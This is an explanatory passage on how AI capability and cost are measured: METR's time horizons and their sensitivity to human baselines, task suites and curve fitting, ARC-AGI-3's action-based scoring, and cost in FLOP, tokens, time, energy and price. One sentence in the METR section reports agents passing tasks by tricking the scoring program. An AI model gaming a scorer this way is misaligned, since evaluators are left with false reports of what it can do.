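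The training method also affects how easily a task is learned, as it did for the multiplication network of Bai and colleagues, so an evaluator who ranks tasks by ease of learning has to specify both the learner and the training method. Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik accept that no single order holds for all learners and all possible tasks, and they consider the central problem of their research to be finding out where one does hold.

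## Human time and human actions as the unit

People and language models only partly agree on which problems are hard, but people make a convenient reference solver because everyone knows roughly what an hour's work is. Time horizons, which METR, a nonprofit research organisation in Berkeley, California, introduced in 2025, therefore express the abilities of AI agents in human working time. (An agent here is a model whose harness lets it work through a task in many steps.)

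### How METR computes a time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* uses tasks that a program can score automatically, mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. In the suite METR used for most of 2026, the tasks take a person from about one second to at most 30 hours.

METR then pays professionals to do the tasks, asks them to finish as quickly as possible, and times them. These professionals, called baseliners, have about five years of relevant experience on average and generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. Their timed runs are called baselines.

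METR calculates a task's length as the geometric mean of the times from successful baselines. If one person takes one hour and another takes four, the task's length is √(1 × 4) = 2 hours, while the ordinary average would be 2.5. With the geometric mean, someone who takes twice as long as usual cancels out someone who takes half as long. Where METR has no valid baseline, it uses an expert's estimate, as it did for 29% of the 228 tasks that *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* examines.

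Each agent attempts every task several times, and each attempt counts as a pass or a fail. Reviewers look for attempts in which the agent passed by tricking the scoring program, and rescore them. Finally, METR fits a curve for each agent:

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).

Here P is the predicted chance of success on a task that takes people time t, h is the agent's 50% horizon, and β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. This is the item response formula with the logarithm of human time in place of an estimated difficulty. Setting P to 0.8 and solving for t gives

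80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β).

In March 2026 METR put the 50% horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. With a β of about 0.6, which matches METR's figures for this model, the curve predicts success on 82% of one-hour tasks, 80% of 71-minute tasks and 40% of 24-hour tasks. The model's 80% horizon is therefore about a tenth of its 50% horizon. For the earlier models in Kwa, West and colleagues' *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which introduced time horizons, it was about a fifth.

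An agent with a 50% horizon of two hours can succeed consistently on some two-hour tasks and fail consistently on others. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. METR looked at its results on tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours and found that it always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The hours in a time horizon measure how long people take to do the tasks, not how long the AI takes. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they often write code in one go and look fewer things up. If a company moved the same model to chips twice as fast, the model's running time would halve but its time horizon would stay the same, unless some attempts had been hitting METR's time limit. A time horizon therefore depends on the people who supply the task times,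 but not on the machine that runs the AI.

### How the number depends on the people

In a note of January 2026, METR estimates that other reasonable conventions for human times could change the horizons by a factor of more than 1.25. Timing top engineers, such as those at AI companies, or people who already know the project would shorten every horizon, because both groups would be faster than METR's baseliners. The baseliners are new to the project, so a two-hour task is closer to two hours of work for a new hire or a freelancer than for an experienced member of the team. Replacing the geometric mean with the arithmetic mean would lengthen the horizons, because it would raise the average times by about 25%.

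Counting failed baselines would also raise the horizons. METR leaves them out because people often failed for irrelevant reasons. But suppose two people finish a task in two hours each and a third gives up after six. The task's official length is two hours, although the third attempt suggests it would take some professionals more than six. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data with failed attempts included, and the horizons rose by 28% to 47%.

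Even successful baselines vary widely. In its March 2026 note, METR estimates that 80% of them are within a factor of about three of the task's true length. On the same assumptions, the geometric mean of four baselines has an 80% chance of being within a factor of about 1.6. Expert estimates are less accurate than a single baseline, with 80% of them within a factor of four.

These errors don't average out for the strongest models, because a task is more likely to appear among the longest if its length is an overestimate. The tasks that matter most for the best agents are therefore probably shorter than their official lengths. METR tried to correct for this by adding noise to the task lengths, measuring how the horizons changed, and extrapolating back to zero noise. With METR's usual type of curve, the correction lowered the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 by 25% to 40%, but METR warns that the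 true effect could be anywhere from nothing to a 60% reduction.

The growth rate is much more stable than the horizons. If every baseliner had worked twice as fast, all task lengths and horizons would be half as long, but the horizons would double just as often. ErnestScribbler found that a systematic error as large as the typical spread between people changes the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changes by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

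METR's figures could still understate the growth rate if stronger baseliners generally took the harder tasks. Suppose a typical baseliner would need one hour for an easy task and 16 hours for a hard one, but the hard task went to someone twice as fast, who finished in eight. An AI that progresses from the first task to the second has then gone through three doublings on METR's scale and four on a scale based on the typical baseliner. ErnestScribbler could not test for this bias and has asked METR for the data.

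In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that the results rest on a very small and biased sample of METR's peers. This is a serious problem if a horizon of, say, five hours is taken literally, but a smaller one for claims about growth, unless the bias varies with task length. Witkin also criticises the tasks as unrealistic because they are scored automatically, involve no other agents and rarely punish mistakes. METR acknowledges these differences and has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when someone judges their work as a whole than when an automatic test scores it.

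### How the number depends on the tasks

Early in 2026, METR replaced its original suite, version 1.0, with version 1.1. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, which brought the total from 170 to 228. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR then estimated the horizons of 14 models again, including these:

| Model | Horizon in suite 1.0 (minutes) | Horizon in suite 1.1 (minutes) | Change |
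|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 (version 1106) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

METR attributes the changes mainly to the new task suite and random variation between runs, and only slightly to the new testing software. The new figures generally fall within the old confidence intervals, but those intervals are wide. For GPT-5, the 95% confidence interval was 68 to 281 minutes with the old suite and is 117 to 480 minutes with the new one.

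Progress looks faster in suite 1.1 because the older models' horizons are shorter than in the old suite and the newer models' are longer. GPT-5's horizon is about 26 times that of the first GPT-4 in the old suite and about 61 times in the new one. For models released since 2023, the doubling time is 165 days in the old suite and 131 in the new one. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, so the two suites measure slightly different things.

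A few tasks can have a large effect on the measured horizons of the strongest models. When METR left out the roughly 15% of its tasks that are public, most horizons changed by no more than 10%, but that of Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of the drop came from the five tasks of RE-Bench, a set of research engineering problems on which the model did especially well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR found no sign that the model had memorised these five.

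The shape of the curve also affects the horizon. When METR changed every Claude Opus 4.6 failure on tasks shorter than 15 minutes to a success, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, while its 80% horizon almost doubled to over two hours. Better results should not lower the 50% horizon, but the original failures had flattened the curve. A curve with a high β predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so a few careless failures there lower the fitted β, and the flatter curve takes longer to fall to 50%. There are hardly any very long tasks to correct the fit. Other reasonable curves lower the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35% and raise their 80% horizons by up to 100%.

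The differences are far larger outside software. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found horizons of 50 to more than 200 minutes for mathematics contests, science questions and programming. Horizons for operating a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter but growing at a similar rate. METR's January 2026 note puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

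Even within AI research, a horizon depends on the kind of work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October 2026 its agents' success rate on internal research tasks rose from 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four human hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. The agents had therefore not quite reached a 50% horizon of two to four hours on these tasks, although METR had estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 that spring. The two figures come from different models, tasks and ways of estimating human time, which is also a reason to quote a horizon only with its set of tasks. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models for users.

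### Longer tasks and tasks that need judgment

By May 2026 the best models were close to the upper end of suite 1.1. METR added an early version of Claude Mythos to its chart that month, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. It had managed to get baselines for only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. Four attempts at a 40-hour task would take 160 hours of expert labour, and some might fail and not count. Higher standards of reliability would require more tasks as well as longer ones. METR estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 very different tasks in each range of lengths, with errors in far fewer than 1% of them.

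On 20 November 2026 METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update covering publicly available models and abilities that could speed up AI research. Its full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, reports that METR added more open-ended tasks and tasks with much longer estimated human times than those in the original suite. Some capabilities are still growing exponentially. The article gives a doubling time of four months for the earlier chart, close to the 131 days from suite 1.1. When METR introduced time horizons in March 2025, it estimated a doubling time of seven months for models going back to 2019.

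The update also includes tasks that require judgment. In one, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers scored them. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of these evaluations useful. In another task, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Companies can train models intensively on code and mathematics because a program can check the answers, but this training is harder to apply to choosing a research question. A model may therefore do very well on a 20-hour programming task and badly on a judgment that takes a person 20 minutes. Adding longer programming tasks would extend the suite's scale but would not reveal this gap.

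### Human time and difficulty for AI

METR's curve is based on the assumption that a task gets harder for AI by the same amount each time its human time doubles. The statisticians Drew Nguyen and William Fithian tested this assumption in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (October 2026), using the results of 26 AIs on METR's 228 tasks.

They gave each task its own difficulty, which depends on its human time, the family of similar tasks it belongs to, and a remainder specific to the task. They used a flexible curve, rather than a straight line, to describe how difficulty rises with the logarithm of human time. The curve can bend but never go down, and it is the same for all 26 AIs. METR had previously tried a separate flexible curve for each model, but these did no better than its usual method, probably because each curve was fitted to too little data.

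The fitted curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere. Increasing an AI's time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. For example, suppose that an AI's log-odds of success on a task are its ability minus the task's difficulty, and that difficulty is 0 for 3-minute tasks, 0.5 for 30-minute tasks and 4 for five-hour tasks. The first increase would then require ability to rise by 0.5, and the second by 3.5. These numbers are invented, but the fitted curve has the same general shape.

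| AI | Ability | 50% horizon | Success on 3-minute tasks | Success on 30-minute tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 3 minutes | 50% | 38% |
| B | 0.5 | 30 minutes | 62% | 50% |
| C | 4 | 5 hours | 98% | 97% |

On METR's chart, the step from model A to model B is the same size as the step from B to C, but in practice B is only slightly better than A, while C rarely fails at tasks that B fails half the time.

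Nguyen and Fithian tested their curve by predicting results on families of tasks left out of the fit. It was more accurate than a straight line with the same slope for every AI on all twelve of their measures, and that line was more accurate than METR's original method on eleven. The improvement is largest for AIs with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, mostly from the time of GPT-4. The curves nearly coincide for the strongest AIs, so the flat stretch is not a reason to doubt their horizons. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

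Tasks that take people the same amount of time can differ in difficulty for a particular AI. If an AI's chance of success depended only on human time, and repeated attempts were independent, about 60% of the sets of attempts by one AI at one task would be all successes or all failures. The actual figure is 83%. The AI usually either has a method for the task or does not, and human time only roughly predicts which.

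Over the whole range from seconds to many hours, human time predicts how difficult a task is for AI well, at least for software. Between 2 and 30 minutes, however, it hardly predicts which task is harder. A task that takes a person 25 minutes may well be no harder for an AI than one that takes 3. Equal ratios of human time therefore correspond to unequal differences in difficulty. This is a bigger problem for a common scale than a wrong unit would be, because a wrong unit would change all the numbers by the same factor and leave comparisons intact.

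Human time does not predict AI success well in every domain. METR found only a weak relationship in tasks that involve understanding videos, where models could answer questions about hour-long films. OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and AI success on SWE-Lancer, a set of paid freelance programming jobs, even though price should be a reasonable substitute for the hours a job takes. METR says the reasons are still unclear. Nguyen and Fithian also cite a study by Matthias Mertens and colleagues in which human time predicted AI success poorly across a broad range of economically relevant tasks.

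The straight part of the curve also may not continue beyond 30 hours, where METR has started to add tasks. If the curve flattened again, horizons could jump from a week to a month with little improvement in the AI, and if it became steeper, real progress could look like stagnation. Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, argues more generally that no existing measure of AI capability has equal intervals, so claims that a model was "a big leap" or that progress is exponential may reflect the choice of scale.

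Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each AI's ability directly, without converting it into minutes. After they rescaled and shifted these abilities to fit METR's chart, the abilities matched METR's horizons almost perfectly, and more closely than the horizons from their own curve did. METR's straight line pools results from tasks of all lengths, so the flat stretch has little influence on it. The chart may therefore be a good record of how AIs compare on these 228 tasks, while the minutes on its vertical axis are less accurate in the middle.

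### Counting actions in unfamiliar games

The ARC Prize Foundation's benchmark ARC-AGI-3 also compares AIs with people, but it counts actions instead of minutes. It consists of simple turn-based games without instructions. A player has to find out by trial and error what each move does and how to win, and then get through a series of levels. For each level that an AI completes, its score is

(human actions / AI actions)²,

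up to a cap. An AI that needs twice as many actions as the human baseline gets 25% for the level, and one that needs three times as many gets 11%. The cap limits how much an AI can gain by using fewer actions than the baseline, so that a few lucky levels can't make up for many poor ones.

The foundation first used the second-best human player's action count on each level as the baseline, then switched to the upper median, which is the higher of the two middle values when the number of players is even. Suppose eight people complete a level in 20, 24, 30, 36, 48, 60, 75 and 90 actions, and an AI takes 60. The second-best player took 24, so the old rule gives the AI a score of (24/60)² = 16%. The upper median is 48, so the new rule gives the same play a score of (48/60)² = 64%.

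Within one level, the new baseline multiplies all scores below the cap by the same factor, so it cannot change which of two AIs is ahead. It can change their overall ranking across several levels, because the gap between a very good player and a typical one is larger on some levels than on others. On a second level, for example, people might differ little, with a second-best count of 40 and an upper median of 44.

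| AI | Actions on level 1 | Actions on level 2 | Average score, second-best player | Average score, upper median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 60 | 100 | 16% | 42% |
| Y | 120 | 64 | 22% | 32% |

If both levels count equally, Y is ahead under the old rule and X under the new one. Action counts are exact and don't depend on the machine, but a score that divides them by human counts depends on which people the benchmark uses as its baseline, as a time horizon does.

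In March 2026 the leading models scored below 1%. Later that year, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of the levels, although its total score depended on the harness. The switch to a median baseline makes earlier and later scores hard to compare, but it can't account for an increase this large, and the comparison with the median human counts actions directly. The cap also matters more with a median baseline, because once an AI reaches it on most levels, the score can't distinguish it from an AI that needs even fewer actions.

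Only moves in the game count as actions. Between two moves, a model can write thousands of tokens, compare several theories about the rules and work through the consequences of a plan without lowering its score. People can also think for as long as they like before a move without adding to their action count. In a game whose rules are unknown, each move tests how the game works, and the number of moves measures how much experience a player needs to win.

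Counting actions is useful when experience is risky or slow to gather, as it is for a robot that can break things or a laboratory where each trial takes a day. But the count leaves out a player's prior experience. Someone who has played hundreds of similar games needs fewer moves to recognise a key or a door, and a model's training may have included many such games.

Scoring by the number of actions also leaves out computation. Two models that each finish a level in 48 actions receive the same score, even if one writes 100 tokens before each action and the other writes 100,000, for totals of 4,800 and 4.8 million tokens.

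## Operations, tokens, seconds, energy and money as units of cost

Action counts leave out computation, which evaluators measure in tokens, arithmetic operations, seconds, energy or money. The choice of unit often changes which of two systems appears to have used less. Suppose two language models solve the same problem. System A has 30 billion parameters, or weights, and writes 20,000 tokens. System B has 200 billion parameters and writes 4,000 tokens. Both use all their parameters for every token. The last three rows of the table also depend on assumptions about speed, power and price.

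| Unit | System A | System B | Lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens written | 20,000 | 4,000 | B |
| Operations (FLOP) | 1.2 × 10^15 | 1.6 × 10^15 | A |
| Time | 97 seconds | 50 seconds | B |
| Energy used by the chips | 1.0 watt-hours | 1.3 watt-hours | A |
| Price | 4.0 cents | 3.2 cents | B |

*The Efficiency Misnomer* (Dehghani, Arnab and colleagues, 2021), an early paper on this problem, concluded that no single measure of cost is enough, and that researchers who report only one can misrepresent a model's efficiency without knowing it. The paper compared versions of the Transformer, the design behind most language models, by number of parameters, FLOP and speed. The Universal Transformer reuses the same parameters in every layer, so it looks efficient by parameter count but not by FLOP. The Switch Transformer has very many parameters but uses only some of them for each token, so it looks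 inefficient by parameter count but efficient by FLOP and speed.

### Operations

To process one token, a language model multiplies each of its weights by a number and adds the product to a running sum. That is two operations per weight, so a model with N parameters needs about 2N FLOP per token. For system A this gives 2 × 30 billion × 20,000 = 1.2 × 10^15 FLOP, and for system B it gives 2 × 200 billion × 4,000 = 1.6 × 10^15 FLOP.

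The same rule applies to input tokens. A prompt of 10,000 tokens would add 0.6 × 10^15 FLOP for A and 4 × 10^15 for B. The figures in the table are for a prompt short enough to ignore.

Many current models are mixtures of experts, which send each token through only a few of their many blocks of weights. Only the parameters a token uses, called active parameters, count toward its FLOP. Qwen3-235B-A22B, for example, has 235 billion parameters but activates 22 billion per token, so *LLM-as-Jev* (2026) counts 44 billion FLOP per token instead of 470 billion.

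The 2N rule leaves out attention, the mechanism by which a model relates each token to the earlier ones. Every layer has several attention heads. For each earlier token, a head first computes how relevant it is and then adds a share of its content to a weighted average. Both steps take one multiplication and one addition for each number in the head's vectors, so a token with L tokens before it needs a further

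4 × layers × heads × head size × L

*Inference economics of language models* (Erdil, 2025) and *Calibration-Free Early Stopping for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via E-processes* (2026) both use this term. Over an output of T tokens, L grows from 0 to T, and the total is about 2 × layers × heads × head size × T² FLOP.

Suppose A has 60 layers with 50 heads each, B has 100 layers with 100 heads each, and all heads have size 128. Attention then adds 0.31 × 10^15 FLOP for A and 0.04 × 10^15 for B, which brings the totals to 1.51 × 10^15 and 1.64 × 10^15. If both systems wrote twice as many tokens, A would need 3.63 × 10^15 FLOP and B 3.36 × 10^15, so B would then need fewer operations than A.

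Anyone who knows a model's architecture and the number of tokens can calculate these figures without running the model, but outsiders don't know the number of active parameters in many commercial models.

#### Precision, utilisation and sparsity

A FLOP count ignores how precise the numbers are. Multiplying two 4-bit numbers counts the same as multiplying two 16-bit numbers, though the chip has to move only a quarter as much data. Moving data often takes longer than the arithmetic. In Erdil's simplest model, a chip that serves b requests at once writes one token for each of them in

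max(pN / M, 2Nb / C)

seconds, where p is the number of bytes per weight, M is the number of bytes the chip can read from memory per second, and C is the number of operations it can perform per second.

Suppose system A runs on one chip with M = 3.3 × 10^12 and C = 10^15. With 16-bit weights, the chip needs 18 milliseconds to read the weights but only 0.06 milliseconds to do the arithmetic for one request, so it performs about 0.3% of the operations it could. *The Framework Tax* (2023) calls this ratio of observed to peak FLOP per second hardware utilisation, and warns that FLOP counts often fail to predict real speed. With 8-bit weights, the reading time falls to 9 milliseconds and the model generates text twice as fast, but the FLOP count stays the same.

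Dehghani and colleagues point out that sparse models often need far fewer FLOP, sometimes by several orders of magnitude, without becoming faster to the same degree. If most of a model's weights are zero, a program can in principle skip them, but skipping scattered zeros is inefficient on chips where memory access takes far longer than arithmetic. Mixtures of experts lose time sending tokens to the right blocks.

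Ignoring memory access also underestimates the resources that small models use to write long outputs. While a model writes, it stores data about every earlier token for use in attention. *Kinetics* (Sadhukhan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that Qwen3-0.6B needs 3.5 gigabytes for 32,000 tokens, almost three times the size of its own weights. The 32-billion-parameter version needs only 8 gigabytes, although it is about fifty times larger. *Kinetics* therefore multiplies memory access by the ratio of a chip's arithmetic speed to its memory speed, and adds the result to the FLOP count.

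When Qwen3 models were compared on AIME 2024, a mathematics contest, by FLOP alone, every model size was the best choice over a meaningful part of the budget range. When memory was also counted, the 14-billion-parameter model beat the 4- and 8-billion-parameter versions even at accuracies below 40%. The combined count predicts real costs better than FLOP alone but is less machine-independent, because the conversion factor comes from a particular chip, NVIDIA's B200.

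### Tokens

Providers usually charge by the token, so token counts are easy to obtain. But each family of models has its own tokeniser, the program that divides text into tokens. *How Long Is a Piece of String?* (Roberts, Han and Albanie, 2026) found that "antidisestablishmentarianism" is four tokens for the model Fuyu and nine for early Llama models. Across ten tokenisers, the average number of characters per token differed by about 20% to 50% for most kinds of text, and by 100% for emojis and long strings of digits.

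Tokenisers also change between versions of a model. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7, it warned that the same input could produce up to 1.35 times as many tokens as before. If an evaluator compared the token use of Opus 4.6 and 4.7, part of any increase could come from the tokeniser rather than longer answers.

Differences are much larger in some other languages. One way to compare languages is to divide the number of tokens a text takes by the number the same content takes in a reference language. Error bounds in *Token-as-a-Utility* (Aun, Liew and colleagues, 2026) imply that this ratio differs between models by a factor of about 1.3 for Malay and about five for Tamil. If token counts are divided by text length instead, the result depends on the unit of length. In *Two Emojis of Difference* (2026), Bangla prompts take fewer tokens than English ones per byte of source text (1.11 against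 1.45) but twice as many per character (2.93 against 1.45), because a Bangla character takes up 2.64 bytes on average.

Even one model can use different numbers of tokens for the same text, because it can write a word as one long token or several short ones. *Tokenization Multiplicity Leads to Arbitrary Price Variation in LLM-as-a-service* (2025) sent each prompt to several models 100 times. Two open models regularly wrote identical answers with different numbers of tokens, so a provider charging per token would charge different prices for the same answer.

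Providers report tokens differently. Many models write hidden "thinking" tokens before the visible answer, and customers can't easily check how many. In *FinRetrieval* (2026), a test of looking up financial data, the median query used about 75,000 tokens with Claude models, 28,000 with OpenAI's and 9,000 with Google's. *FinRetrieval* attributes the gap to how providers report thinking tokens.

The amount of computation per token also depends on the model. By the 2N rule, a token takes 60 billion FLOP in system A and 400 billion in system B. Within one model, tokens and operations usually rise and fall together. *Calibration-Free Early Stopping for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via E-processes* describes a method that interrupts a model's reasoning to check whether it already has an answer. The checks increased tokens by 45% to 85% and FLOP by 43% to 83%.

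### Seconds

A model's running time is easy to measure, but it depends on the chips, the software and how many other people are using them. Dehghani and colleagues distinguish latency, the time one request takes, from throughput, the number of requests a system completes per second. A machine that processes 100 examples together in one second has a throughput of 100 examples per second and a latency of one second.

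Processing requests together is called batching. In the example with one chip, reading A's weights takes 18 milliseconds whether the chip writes a token for one user or for each of a hundred, because once it has read a weight, it can use it for all of them. Up to about 300 requests, each additional request adds almost no time, if we ignore attention. Beyond that, the arithmetic takes longer than reading the weights, and every user waits longer for each token.

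A provider can also spread a model over many chips, which then have to exchange intermediate results. Erdil finds that, for models that use all their parameters, the shortest achievable time per token grows roughly with the square root of the number of parameters. If a model with 8 billion parameters generates 400 tokens per second, then by this rule system A generates about 207 and system B about 80. At these speeds, A needs 20,000 / 207 ≈ 97 seconds and B needs 4,000 / 80 = 50 seconds.

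A different service plan could reverse this order. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that Claude Opus 5 writes 52.8 tokens per second and has a fast mode at about 2.5 times the standard speed. If only system A had such a mode, its time would fall to 39 seconds, with the same model and the same tokens.

More chips can't remove all of the waiting, because a model normally needs one token before it can compute the next. Each token takes one pass through the network, so A needs 20,000 passes in a row and B needs 4,000. This number is the same on any chip, but some decoding methods can reduce it. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them in a single pass.

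*LLM-as-Jev* counts both FLOP and sequential passes, since measured times and prices depend on hardware, precision, batching and caching. It tests Qwen3.5-4B on 231 questions with given answer options. Without thinking, the model gets 81.4% right with two passes per question. With up to 4,096 tokens of thinking, it gets 94.8% right with 1,824 passes on average. Thinking increases the number of passes 912-fold but the number of FLOP only 4.4-fold, because reading the question already accounts for much of the arithmetic.

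Commercial models can also slow down without writing many more tokens. In *FinRetrieval*, turning on reasoning raised token use by at most 20%, but OpenAI's model took 31.2 seconds per query instead of 9.9.

### Energy

Outsiders can estimate the energy an AI system uses, but usually only its operator can measure all of it. The result also depends on the measurement boundary, which determines what equipment and activities count. Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, give figures for the median text prompt in Google's Gemini app in May 2025:

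| Part of the system | Watt-hours per prompt |
|---|---|
| AI chips at work | 0.14 |
| Ordinary processors and memory | 0.06 |
| Idle machines in reserve | 0.02 |
| Cooling and other data centre overhead | 0.02 |
| Total | 0.24 |

A narrower method, closer to earlier studies, counts only the AI chips in the most efficient tenth of data centres and gives 0.10 watt-hours for the same service. Even the full figure leaves out training, the user's device and the internet connection. For Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, Elsworth and colleagues found that two earlier methods gave about 1.7 and 0.28 watt-hours per prompt (about 580 and 3,600 prompts per kilowatt-hour).

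Suppose systems A and B run on chips that draw 600 watts and operate at 20% of their peak of 10^15 operations per second. A then uses 6 seconds of chip time and 1 watt-hour, and B uses 8 seconds and 1.33 watt-hours. (A's user waits much longer than 6 seconds because the chips serve other requests at the same time.) If A's long outputs filled the memory and forced the provider to use smaller batches, A's utilisation might fall to 10%, which would double its energy use to 2 watt-hours, more than B's.

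The order can also appear to reverse if providers count the energy of different parts of the system. Elsworth and colleagues estimate that the full system uses 1.72 times as much energy as the active chips. Multiplying the chip energy of both systems by this factor gives 1.72 watt-hours for A and 2.29 for B, so A still uses less. But if A's provider published the full-system figure and B's published only the chip energy, A would appear to use more, at 1.72 watt-hours against 1.33.

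Energy figures also go out of date quickly. The median Gemini prompt in May 2025 used 33 times less energy than a year earlier. Elsworth and colleagues attribute a factor of 23 to better models and a factor of 1.4 to better use of the machines.

#### Why one request has no exact share

When a chip processes requests in batches, the energy or chip time used by each request also depends on how many others share its batch. Suppose that in each round, the chip generates one token per request, reading 60 gigabytes of weights once plus one gigabyte of stored data for each request. For a batch of thirty requests, it reads 60 + 30 = 90 gigabytes per round, or 3 gigabytes per token. If it processes the same requests one at a time, it reads 61 gigabytes per token, about twenty times as much.

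Aun and colleagues use this effect to prove that a meter's readings for individual requests can't simultaneously add up across requests, be independent of other users' traffic, and exactly match the resources used. If the readings don't depend on traffic, each of the thirty requests gets the same reading whether it runs alone or with the others, so the total is also the same, even though the chip did far more work in one case. An evaluator who reports the energy of one attempt therefore has to choose a batch size or a rule for dividing shared resource use among the requests.

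### Money

A buyer can see exactly what a run costs, but the price also covers the provider's hardware, staff and profit. Providers usually set one price per million input tokens and a higher one per million output tokens. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) lists prices per million output tokens of $0.50 for Grok-4.1-Fast and $60 for OpenAI's o1 on 24 September 2026. If system A uses 20,000 output tokens at $2 per million and system B uses 4,000 at $8 per million, A's answer costs 4 cents and B's costs 3.2 cents. If A's provider lowered its price to $1.50, A's answer would cost 3 cents, less than B's, even though neither system had changed.

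Current models often show the same pattern. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Price Reversal Phenomenon*, ran eight reasoning models on nine sets of tasks and compared every pair of models on each set. In 21.8% of the 252 comparisons, the model with the lower list price cost more to run. *The Price of Thinking* (2026) reports a later figure of roughly one in three, based on 336 comparisons.

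Gemini 3 Flash's list price for one million input and one million output tokens was 78% lower than GPT-5.2's, but running it on all the tasks cost $643, compared with $527 for GPT-5.2. This was mainly because Gemini wrote about 209 million thinking tokens, while GPT-5.2 wrote 34 million. On one contest problem about a lottery, both models answered correctly, but GPT-5.2 wrote 1,023 tokens and Gemini wrote 12,335, which made Gemini's answer 2.5 times as expensive. A single run can also be misleading, because the number of thinking tokens varied by a factor of up to 9.7 across repeated runs of the same query.

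Prices don't follow operations closely either. *LLM-as-Jev* estimates that thinking for up to 4,096 tokens makes an answer 15 times as expensive, although it takes only 4.4 times as many FLOP. The estimate assumes that output tokens cost five times as much as input tokens, which is typical. Output tokens cost more because writing them one at a time uses chips less efficiently than reading a prompt all at once. Price lists also group models of different sizes together. Fireworks charges $0.20 per million tokens for any model with 4 to 16 billion parameters that it doesn't list separately, so the price per operation can differ by a factor of four within that group.

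Competition can change prices faster than technology does. According to *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026), reasoning models went from costing 83 times as much per token as other models to about half as much within two quarters, mainly because of the release of DeepSeek-R1. *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) points out that a company running a model on its own hardware can have very different costs from one that pays per token.

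#### Caching discounts

An AI agent often sends the same text to a model many times as its conversation grows. Providers can cache the results of processing that text, and they charge less for cached tokens. In the first set of runs in *Think or Remember* (2026), an agent program called CLM cost 62% as much as one called Summary when both kept the model's earlier reasoning, but 156% as much when both dropped it. Both comparisons used the same prices per million tokens, which were $0.40 for new input, $0.08 for cached input and $1.60 for output.

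At these prices, a run that rereads a million cached tokens and writes 10,000 costs 9.6 cents, while a run that reads 300,000 new tokens and writes 50,000 costs 20 cents. Without the caching discount, the first run would cost 41.6 cents, more than the second.

The discount can also be larger than the real saving. A cached token still takes up memory, and the model has to read its stored data for every token it writes. Aun and colleagues calculate that, in a typical request with 420 output tokens, a cached input token uses 64% of the resources of an uncached one, while providers charge as little as 5% to 10% of the uncached price.

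A price cut doesn't necessarily make a task cheaper. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, found in September that Claude Fable 5.1 cost 20% more per task than Fable 5, even though Anthropic had cut the price of reading from the cache by 75%.

### Pricing a person's work

The choice of boundary matters even more in comparisons with people. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that human testers received $115 for a 90-minute session and attempted about nine games each. That is $12.78 per attempted game, plus a $5 bonus for each game they completed.

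ARC Prize also calculates the cost of the brain's energy alone. A brain uses about 20 watts, or 0.03 kilowatt-hours in a 90-minute session. At $0.20 per kilowatt-hour, that costs 0.6 cents per session, or 0.067 cents per game.

The first figure is about 19,000 times the second. The number of games and the length of the session cancel out, so this factor is the ratio of two hourly rates, $76.67 for the person and $0.004 for 20 watts of electricity. The fee pays for someone's time and willingness to take part. The energy figure leaves out both, as well as the energy used by the rest of the body, and prices the brain's energy as electricity.

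Other boundaries give results in between. For example, a person's whole body uses about 100 watts, and someone who spends $10 a day on 2,000 kilocalories of food pays about $4.30 per kilowatt-hour. Each game would then cost about 7 cents in food, roughly 100 times the electricity figure and less than a hundredth of the pay.

ARC Prize considers the brain's energy a closer proxy for comparison with AI. But the costs it reports for GPT-6 Astra, such as $18,817 for the run that scored 99.9%, are in dollars at the provider's prices, which have to cover much more than electricity. The closer human equivalent of these costs is therefore the fee. The brain's 0.03 kilowatt-hours should be compared with the energy used by the chips.

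### Which unit to use

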